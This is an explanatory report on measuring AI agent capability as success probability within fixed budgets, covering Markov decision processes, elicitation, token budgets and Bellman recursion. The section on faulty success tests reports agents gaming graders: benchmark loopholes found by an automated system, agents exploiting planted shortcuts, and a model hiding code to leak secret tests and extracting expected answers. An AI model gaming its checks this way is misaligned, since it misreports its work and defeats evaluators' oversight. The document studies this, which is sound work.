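# Success probability within a fixed number of steps as a measure of AI agent capability

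## What is measured when an agent attempts a long task

The success probability of an AI agent is the chance that it completes a task before it runs out of steps, tokens or time. An agent here means a language model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. Evaluators estimate the probability by letting an agent attempt tasks and counting how often it succeeds. They use the results to compare models, track the field's progress and judge whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Mathematicians studied the same quantity long before language models existed, for instance when they worked out how a gambler should bet to maximize the chance of reaching a target sum within a fixed number of rounds.

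### One attempt

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with the evaluation organisation METR, includes a task in which an agent must rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The agent never sees the source code, but it has the documentation and a set of example tests, and it can run the original program with any arguments and look at the output. It works in a container without internet access, using a command line, a text editor, a tool that runs its code against the example tests, and a tool for submitting. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

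The attempt runs as a loop. The model reads the record so far and writes a command, the scaffold executes it, and the output is added to the record. The loop repeats until the agent submits or the budget runs out. The scoring software then copies the submitted code to a separate machine without the original program and compares outputs on every test, including tests the agent never saw (about a third of the total, on average across the benchmark). The attempt counts as a success only if every output matches exactly.

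Claude Opus 4.7 worked on gotree for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-produced versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an edge case in a niche command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI considers these versions near-perfect, but they count as failures under the benchmark's rule.

Each attempt at a task ends in a pass or a fail, and the same agent may pass one attempt and fail the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Epoch AI therefore runs each task three times. The success rate is the fraction of runs that pass. It estimates the agent's success probability, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but with three runs the rate itself can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

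### The attempt as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such an attempt is the Markov decision process. For a fixed number of steps, it has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026, *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*).

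| Part | Meaning | In the gotree attempt |
|---|---|---|
| States | Everything about the situation that can affect what happens next | Files in the container, running programs, budget left |
| Actions | What the agent can do at a step | A command, an edit, a test run, a submission |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | How the container responds to a command |
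| Reward | A number that the agent receives at each step | 1 when a submission passes every test, otherwise 0 |
| Starting distribution | The chance of each possible starting state | An empty workspace with documentation and examples |
| Horizon *T* | The maximum number of steps in one attempt | The number of steps that the token and time limits leave room for |

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A limit on tokens, money or time fits the model as long as the state includes how much of the budget remains.

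The agent sees only part of the state. In the gotree task, for example, it cannot see the hidden tests and does not know how commands it has not yet tried will behave. It has only its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the attempt. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a language agent as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent conditions each action on the history. An action in this model is a whole string of tokens, and the environment changes only once the string is complete. One can also treat the history as the state, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process but with an enormous number of states.

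A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions, for every history. The model's weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the scaffold together determine the policy. Strictly speaking, changing one sentence of the prompt produces a different policy, which may have a different success probability.

Decision theory mostly deals with expected reward, the average total reward over the random course of an attempt. To get a success probability out of it, let the reward be 1 at the step where the agent succeeds and 0 at every other step, and let the attempt end there. The total reward *R* is then 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. Writing *J*(π) for the expected total reward of policy π,

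*J*(π) = 1 × Pr(*R* = 1) + 0 × Pr(*R* = 0) = Pr(*R* = 1),

which is the probability of success within *T* steps. Any theorem about expected total reward over a finite horizon thus applies to success probabilities as well. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, make the same move for a process that should reach a set of good states before it falls into a set of bad ones. Their process has no fixed step limit, but an exhausted budget can count as one of the bad states.

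The equation requires a reward without partial credit. Suppose the evaluator instead awarded the fraction of tests passed. An agent that always passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests would average 0.9995 but have a success probability of 0. An agent that produced a perfect program half the time and nothing otherwise would have an average and a success probability of 0.5. It is debatable which agent is the better programmer. Pass-or-fail scoring ranks the second higher by definition, and for gotree it discards nearly everything an engineer would want to know.

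### Where the idea comes from

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. It solves a problem of many successive decisions by starting from the last decision and working backwards, and it is still the basic method for Markov decision processes. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage then built a general theory around the chance of reaching a goal in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). They showed that a gambler who wants to reach a fixed sum, with even or worse odds and no time limit, can play optimally by always staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) compares strategies by their chance of reaching a target state within *t* steps, for all sufficiently large *t*, and shows that there is not always a strategy that no other beats in this sense.

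*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes how methods for evaluating language models grew more complex along with the models, from single questions and answers, to open-ended chat, and finally to benchmarks that give an agent a task and score only the outcome. Well-known examples of such benchmarks are SWE-bench, in which the agent has to resolve real issues from software projects on GitHub, and WebArena, in which it has to complete tasks on realistic websites.

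### The horizon of an attempt and METR's time horizon

The word "horizon" has two meanings in this field. In decision theory, it is the limit on the length of an attempt, while METR's time horizon measures how hard the tasks are that an agent can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task duration, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour time horizon need not work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR also limits the tokens and time for each run, and that limit is a horizon in the older, decision-theory sense.

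The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps it requires. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for measuring agent reliability, records human time separately from the number of tool calls a correct solution should need, because a pilot study found that the two can diverge considerably from one domain to another.

Both METR's measure and an ordinary leaderboard score combine results from many tasks. The set of tasks, with the weight each one carries, is the task distribution. In the formal setup of *TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, a task is drawn at random from such a distribution, the policy attempts it, and the attempt earns 1 or 0. The MirrorCode leaderboard has 15 programs, each in two programming languages, so a model's score is based on 90 attempts across 30 tasks. A model can have a high success probability on gotree and a low average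 over the 30 tasks, or the reverse.

### Three things that "capability" can mean

Even for a single task with a fixed budget, people who speak of a model's capability may have any of three quantities in mind.

The most modest quantity is the success probability of the agent as tested, meaning the model together with its scaffold and budget. An evaluation measures this directly. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 in two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks for agents working at a command line. The two scores differed by about 20 percentage points at the standard time limit, but most of that gap closed when the agents had up to 32 times as long. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that without a statement of how the testers elicited the performance, a capability claim is "really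 just a claim about a testing configuration".

A more ambitious meaning of "capability" is the best success probability that the model could reach after elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools, budget or further training to bring out its best performance. This is close to the everyday sense of the word. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, in which a system is capable of something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The framework also distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A system that fails an attempt has performed poorly but may still have the competence.

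*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that gap in experiments with six models in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation with tasks such as putting a heated mug on a side table. The researchers collected 116 moments at which an agent stood at the destination with an object that still had to be heated, cooled or cleaned. At these moments, a model named JEV gave only 14.6% of its probability to actions that led towards the missing step, and 63.8% to putting the object down at once. When the researchers removed placement from the goal, so that the task was only to heat the mug, the probability of actions towards the missing step rose to 77.6%. So JEV could pick the right step, but it favoured an easier subgoal when the goal included one. A general hint about dependencies between subgoals barely helped any of the six models. A hint with a worked example raised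 one model's success from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered another's from 89.7% to 85.3%, so an evaluator cannot assume that more prompting brings a score closer to the model's best.

METR (2024), in its guidance on elicitation, tells evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best. This is sensible, but it gives only a lower bound on capability, since an untried prompt or tool might do better. Kapoor and colleagues go further and recommend a few long, expensive attempts in which people may help the agent past incidental obstacles. Their agent published a simple app in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were stored. They acknowledge that when the success probability is low, one success shows that the task is feasible but is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

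The most ambitious meaning is the optimal value, which is the highest success probability that any policy can reach on the task within the horizon and does not depend on the model. Strictly, it is the least upper bound of *J*(π) over all policies π, since the existence of a best policy has to be proved.

Suppose an agent has two steps to fix a bug. If it submits its first idea immediately, it passes with probability 0.3. If it uses one step to run the tests and then submits, it passes with probability 0.8. An agent that runs the tests half the time has a success probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55. If the best possible prompt makes the same model run the tests 90% of the time, its success probability rises to 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75. The optimal value is 0.8, which an agent achieves by always running the tests.

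The elicited best (0.75) can never be below the tested figure (0.55) or above the optimal value (0.8), provided that all three refer to the same tools and the same budget. Elicitation often changes the tools or the budget. If the agent had only one step, the optimal value would be 0.3, and a tester who allowed a second step could raise the score well above that. This is consistent with the limit, because the extra step creates a different decision process with its own optimal value.

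The optimal value for the gotree task is 1, because one possible policy types out a correct program from memory and submits it, which succeeds every time. The optimal value is also 1 for any other fixed task with a known solution, a reliable test and enough budget to write the solution down. It therefore does not measure how hard a task is for a model that has to work out the answer. The optimal value is more informative when chance affects the task, for example when the starting state varies between attempts and no memorised answer fits them all.

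The differences matter most at a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that further safety measures apply. An evaluator reports how the agent did as tested, but people who later use or steal the model may have better prompts, better tools and more money, and what they can achieve depends on the elicited best. A low score is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think that the agent's tested performance is close to its elicited best. The rest of this report examines whether a tested success rate can provide such a reason, and what it shows about the elicited best and the optimal value.

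## Setting up the attempt: starting state, budget and success test

A success probability applies only to a specific task setup. Before the first run, the evaluator decides where the agent starts, what it can see, how many steps it may take and which results count as success. These choices fix the starting distribution, observations, horizon and reward of the decision process. Changing any of them can change the probability of success, even with the same model and task description.

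### Starting state, access and memory

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR built a working development environment for each issue, so the agent could start on the problem at once, as the projects' own maintainers would. On an empty machine, it would first have had to install the project's software, and some attempts might have failed at that step. The agent also had internet access, and because the projects are public, it found the human developer's finished solution on GitHub in several runs, which METR excluded.

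A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attempt produces more than that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold used at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Whenever the text passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold makes the model summarise the earlier part of the record and continue from that summary. The model's policy can then no longer use the whole history, and any detail missing from the summary is lost unless the agent can find it again in the environment.

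The same researchers let the agent submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and varied the feedback it received. Under one rule, it learned whether each answer was correct. Under the other, it learned only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with correctness feedback and 9.3 points without it. Extra feedback cannot lower the best achievable success rate, because an agent can ignore it. Whether the evaluator should provide it depends on the real use that the test is meant to represent. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a hard history question usually has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt as a success if any submission was correct, so without feedback a user would still have had to pick the right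 answer from the list.

Repeated runs estimate a single probability only if every run draws its starting state from the same distribution and nothing carries over between runs. If the files from one run stayed in place, the next might start with a half-finished solution or a broken installation. METR launches six independent runs per task for its time horizon measurements, and McFadyen and colleagues ran five for each task and feedback rule. A resumed session still counts as one attempt, however often it is resumed. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents a target of 100 million tokens per task and resumed the same session when an agent quit early.

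### The budget and its unit

Evaluators limit attempts in tokens, steps, money or hours, and converting between these units requires some guesswork. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that a limit of 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench allows about 7.3 million tokens, and that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, allow about 16 million. How much an agent can do within a time limit depends on how fast the provider's computers run. A dollar limit allows more tokens over time as their price falls, and it may or may not cover tool charges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost comparison of security agents, adds the charges for web searches and other paid lookups to the price of the model's tokens.

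Even a budget of "10 million tokens" is ambiguous. At each step, the model rereads the record of the attempt, which is mostly unchanged. Providers cache the processed text, and evaluators may count it every time it is reread or only once. *When Agents Slow Down* counts it every time. It argues that the limit on how much text the model can read at once also limits the input at each step, so the two totals stay roughly proportional over a long run. On a logarithmic scale, switching from one count to the other shifts a curve sideways without changing its shape. Either count therefore works for comparing agents within one study, but nominally equal budgets in two studies may differ greatly if the studies count differently.

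### Why a larger budget cannot lower the optimal value

Write *J*<sub>*b*</sub>(π) for the success probability of policy π with budget *b*, and *V*(*b*) for the optimal value with that budget. Take any policy π for budget *b* and a larger budget *b*′. Let π′ be the policy that acts exactly as π does until it has spent *b*, and then does nothing. Every attempt that succeeds under π also succeeds under π′, so

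*V*(*b*′) ≥ *J*<sub>*b*′</sub>(π′) = *J*<sub>*b*</sub>(π).

This holds for every π, so *V*(*b*′) ≥ *V*(*b*), whether or not a best policy exists. Finding the size of the gain requires a separate calculation that works backwards from the last step.

The highest achievable success probability cannot fall as the budget grows, provided that the larger budget changes nothing else about the task and that a success cannot later be undone. If the task is to keep a web server running until time runs out, the second assumption fails. The server could crash during any extra hour, so the highest achievable success probability can fall as the budget grows. Tasks that end at the first correct submission do not have this problem.

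A real agent can do worse with more steps, because it may not act as it would have with fewer. In the example from the previous section, an agent with two steps runs the tests, submits its fix and passes with probability 0.8. When the same agent is told it has three steps, it decides it has time for a rewrite, spends two steps on that, and submits the result untested, which passes with probability 0.5. The optimal value is still at least 0.8, since the agent could have followed the old plan.

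McFadyen and colleagues saw something similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader scores against doctors' criteria. Models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission instead of the best, scores fell on most of their benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models that found a correct fix kept it.

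Many published curves of success against budget cannot show when a larger budget lowers success. Evaluators usually run the agent once with a large budget, then work out the results for smaller budgets by checking whether it had already succeeded at each point. A success still counts whatever the agent does later, so the curve can only rise or stay flat. This method takes less compute than separate runs for each budget, and *Beyond Success Rate* recommends it because it compares every budget on the same runs. But an agent that knew its budget was small might have submitted sooner, so the curve may understate how often an agent that plans around a small budget would succeed.

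### Slow attempts and hopeless ones

Let τ be the step at which an attempt succeeds, with τ infinite if it never would. The probability of success within *T* steps is Pr(τ ≤ *T*), and the probability of eventual success is Pr(τ < ∞). The difference, Pr(*T* < τ < ∞), is the share of attempts that the limit cut off but that would have succeeded with more steps. A success rate at one budget doesn't distinguish these attempts from those that would never succeed.

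*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, 2026) compares trained policies with the best possible result on a task small enough to check completely. The agent moves one square at a time on an open 8 × 8 grid and has 16 steps to reach a goal square. The longest trip, from corner to corner, takes 14 steps, so the optimal success probability is 1 from every starting square. Policies from one standard training method succeeded from only 44% of starts on average. Across 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed, the figure ranged from 26% to 67%.

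The grid and the trained policy are both deterministic, so Dash could follow the path from every start to its end. Some paths reach the goal, and the rest end in a loop or on a square that the policy never leaves. A path that reaches the goal on step 17 counts as a failure, but it would count as a success if the budget were one step longer. Other paths would fail under any budget. The policy can never reach a goal if it does not step onto it from any neighbouring square, and Dash found that having few or no such squares around a goal predicted most low success rates.

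Nobody can trace every path a language agent might take, but the way its failed attempts end suggests whether a larger budget would help. When McFadyen and colleagues told agents whether their submissions were correct, 39% of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench ran out of tokens, compared with only about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other SWE-Bench Pro failures ended when the scaffold stopped an agent that kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. A larger budget might turn some of the Terminal-Bench failures into successes, but it would do almost nothing for the SWE-Bench Pro failures unless the evaluator also changed something to get the agent unstuck.

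### How much the budget changes the result

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They also included earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12. The first test is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack in 32 stages that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Attempts had much larger token budgets than most published evaluations allow: between 5 and 30 million on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.

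AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its cybersecurity suite, or roughly six tasks, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. An evaluation that stopped at 2.5 million tokens, as AISI's earlier ones did, would have recorded all of these as failures.

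Failing a few tasks can greatly change a summary measure if they are the hardest ones. AISI estimated time horizons for its cybersecurity tasks at 80% success instead of METR's usual 50%. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon grows exponentially, that would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget hides some of their progress.

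AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete a task grew as a power of the time a person needs for it. The exponent was between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, which determine how long the time horizon is. The variation around this trend is large, and AISI has checked the trend only in these two fields.

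Outside cybersecurity the gains varied a great deal. McFadyen and colleagues compared results at a typical published budget with results at their own limit, averaging over the six models:

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
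| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the table starts from the highest published budget for each, and those budgets vary widely. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain differed greatly between models.

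HealthBench is the exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and multiplying the budget by more than 600 barely changed their scores. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues also do not rule out that a different scaffold or a better grader would reveal gains. *Beyond Success Rate* found a similar contrast within cybersecurity: larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve results on a test of investigating attacks from log data. In that test, agents often used the larger budget to run more searches after they had already missed the crucial field.

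Both AISI publications advise evaluators to plot the estimate of Pr(τ ≤ *b*) against the budget *b* instead of reporting a single score. The left end of the curve shows what someone with little money could get out of the model, and the right end shows what a rich company or state could. The curve also shows whether the test stopped too early. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if, at the token limit, it is rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, all ten models tested on the capture-the-flag suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even the highest scores there are lower bounds.

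A flat curve, though, shows only that this agent, with this scaffold and these rules, has stopped gaining from more tokens. A different setup may still get better results. AISI's study used one simple scaffold throughout, and the newest model it tested, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026, so its numbers probably understate what current models can do with large budgets.

### When the success test is wrong

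Everything so far takes the success test for granted. A grader can err in both directions, by passing attempts that did not do the work and by failing attempts that did:

Pr(pass) = Pr(success) + Pr(pass without success) − Pr(success without pass).

Theorems about the optimal value apply to the left-hand side, because the agent earns the reward by passing. If the grader has a loophole, the best policy may use it.

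*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows that loopholes are common in agent benchmarks. Its automated system, BenchJack, directs coding agents to search benchmarks for weaknesses, and found 219 flaws in 10 popular ones. On most of them it achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The optimal value on those benchmarks was therefore close to 1, and a policy could get there without doing any of the intended work. Many of the flaws could be fixed. On four benchmarks, BenchJack cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%, and it fully patched WebArena within three rounds.

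Agents also use loopholes without anyone telling them to. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 points, and agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. The problem may be shrinking. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

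How much this can distort a result became clear when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on what it did with such runs:

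| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of the three rows measures how well the model can do the tasks without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, though it would have been harmless if the cheating had occurred at random. METR considered none of the estimates robust and instead judged the model's ability from other benchmarks and the general trend. The cheating itself also matters for a safety decision, because an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules.

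Evaluators can at least disclose how they score runs in which the agent attempts an exploit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried it out and its commands show the purpose. It also counts attempts that failed or that the agent later undid. Language models read every run, and people check each finding. The published data list every exploit with the score it received, along with 11 borderline cases that the reviewers decided not to count, so readers who disagree with the rule can recompute the success rate.

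False failures come mostly from broken tasks, such as a test that rejects correct solutions or an instruction that omits something essential. If 2 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass, a perfect agent scores 98%. METR doesn't report a time horizon at 99% reliability, partly because some of its tasks may be broken, and it sometimes has to repair tasks during an evaluation.

A grader without loopholes or bugs may still check too little. In the test on open-source projects described above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' automatic tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions as a maintainer would, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every automatic test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would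 need an average of 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the maintainers had needed for the whole job. So the agent had done useful work, but in this sample the pass rate overstated how often it produced finished code.

That result covers one model and a few tasks from projects with high standards, and METR staff did the judging. For a follow-up, METR (2026) had four active maintainers review 296 submissions from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. About half of the submissions that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' judgments were noisy, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged years before. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. METR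 does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because the agents had one try and no reviewer comments, while human developers usually revise their code after feedback.

Some work has no automatic test. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers capabilities that bear on AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). High success rates on automatically graded tasks are thus poor evidence about performance on work that a program can't grade.

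### What a report must state

A success rate has a definite meaning if the report that gives it also states:

- the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and scaffold, including how the scaffold shortens the record of a long attempt;
- the starting state of the environment, and the tools, accounts and internet access that the agent had;
- what the agent could observe, and whether it learned if a submission was correct;
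- the budget and its unit, with the rule for counting cached tokens and tool costs, and whether the agent knew the limit;
- the number of runs per task, and whether the environment was reset between them;
- the rule for success, including how many submissions the agent could make and which of them counted;
- the number of runs in which the agent exploited the grader, how the evaluators looked for them, and the result under each way of treating them;
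- which tasks the evaluators repaired or removed, and how often a human reviewer agreed with the automatic grader;
- the success rate at several budgets, with the share of failed attempts that ran out of budget.

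## When a best policy exists and how to find its success probability

For a task small enough to write out in full, Bellman's method calculates the optimal value exactly by starting at the last step of the attempt and working backwards. It also produces a policy that attains this value, which proves that a best policy exists. The conditions for this are mild, and an agent that reads and writes text nearly always meets them.

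### The Bellman recursion

Let *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*) be the highest success probability from state *s* with *h* steps left. An attempt that has reached the goal has succeeded, so *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(goal) = 1 however many steps remain. An attempt that has ended in failure cannot recover, so *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(failure) = 0. In any other state with no steps left, the agent has run out of budget, so *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = 0. The remaining values follow from the Bellman recursion:

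*V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*s*′),

where *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. To use it, take one action and list the states it may lead to. Look up the best success probability from each of them with one step fewer, and average these numbers according to how likely each state is. Do this for every action and keep the largest average. Singla (2022), in *Markov Decision Process*, gives the general version, which also adds the reward for the current step. For success probabilities, the value of 1 at the goal takes the place of the reward.

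Consider an agent that has two possible actions at the start. "Rash" reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends the attempt in failure. "Careful" leads to a middle state, from which the next step reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The recursion becomes

*V*<sub>*h*</sub>(start) = max{0.3, *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(middle)},

*V*<sub>*h*</sub>(middle) = 0.9 + 0.1 × *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(start).

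Each row of the table needs only the row above it:

| Steps left | Value of rash | Value of careful | Optimal value at the start | Best action at the start | Optimal value in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Rash | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Careful | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Careful | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Careful | 0.993 |

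Careful cannot reach the goal with one step left, but with two or more it is much better than rash. Under the best policy for three steps, the agent starts with careful, then chooses rash if it is back at the start with one step left. Rash has a 30% chance of success, so the policy's success probability is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, compared with 0.9 for always choosing careful.

Randomising does not make up for ignoring the number of steps left. If the agent chooses rash with probability *q* whenever it is at the start, its success probability over three steps is 0.9 − 0.57*q* − 0.03*q*², which is highest at *q* = 0. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the general rule that the best decision in a given state usually changes with the time step when the horizon is finite.

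An agent that does not know its limit is therefore at a disadvantage. Suppose the limit is either three or four steps, and the agent has returned to the start after two. A policy that now chooses rash has an overall success probability of 0.93 under either limit. A policy that chooses careful has 0.9 under the shorter limit and 0.99 under the longer one. An agent that knew the limit could get 0.93 under the shorter and 0.99 under the longer, but an agent that does not know it has no policy that achieves both.

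### The theorem and its proof

If the set of states is countable, each state has finitely many actions, and the horizon is finite, then a single deterministic policy attains the optimal value from every state and for every number of steps left. Its action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left.

For each state and each number of steps left, this policy, π\*, takes an action that gives the largest average in the recursion. If several actions tie, it can take any of them. We still have to show, for every *h*, that no policy succeeds from *s* within *h* steps with probability above *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*), and that π\* succeeds with exactly that probability.

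With no steps left, both are obvious. The attempt has either reached the goal or not, and no policy can change that.

Now suppose that both hold for *h* − 1 steps, and let π be any policy at state *s* with *h* steps left. It may use its whole history and choose at random. Say it takes action *a* with probability π(*a*). The process then moves to some state *s*′ with *h* − 1 steps left. The policy may remember how it got there, but in a Markov decision process the way it got there has no effect on what happens next. From *s*′ onwards it is therefore just another policy with *h* − 1 steps, and by assumption its success probability is at most *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*s*′). Hence

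Pr(π succeeds from *s*) ≤ Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*) Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*s*′) ≤ *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*).

The second inequality holds because the middle expression is a weighted average over actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

For π\*, both inequalities become equalities, because π\* always chooses an action with the largest average and, by assumption, succeeds from the next state *s*′ with probability *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*s*′). So both claims hold for *h* steps. Since they hold for 0 steps, they hold for 1, 2, and so on up to the horizon.

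In *Markovian Policy*, Mansour (1999) used the same backward induction to show that the optimal value depends on the history only through the current state. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) proved the result in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. Their project also fixed a mistake in a textbook proof about a related algorithm for problems without a step limit.

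The proof needs finitely many actions so that there is a largest average, and a finite horizon so that the induction has a starting point. It also assumes that π\* can choose its action in each state without affecting what it does in any other state. A language model cannot do this, because the same weights produce all of its actions.

Without a step limit, a best policy still exists if there are finitely many states and actions, but the Bellman equation may no longer determine its value. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (Li, Guo and Guo, 2023) studies how to minimise the probability of ever reaching a failure state. In one example, a system can either stay where it is forever or move to failure. The lowest probability of failure, *x*, must satisfy *x* = min{*x*, 1}. Every number between 0 and 1 satisfies this equation, although the correct answer is 0. With a step limit, the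 equation has only one solution, because the values with zero steps left are known and determine all the others.

### How much work the recursion takes

For *T* steps, |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, Singla gives a running time proportional to *T* × |*S*|² × |*A*|. On a grid like the one in Dash's experiment, with 64 squares, four moves and 16 steps, that is 16 × 64² × 4, or about 262,000 operations. Comparing all policies one by one would be infeasible, because there are 4<sup>1024</sup> ways to assign a move to every combination of square and steps left, a number with more than 600 digits.

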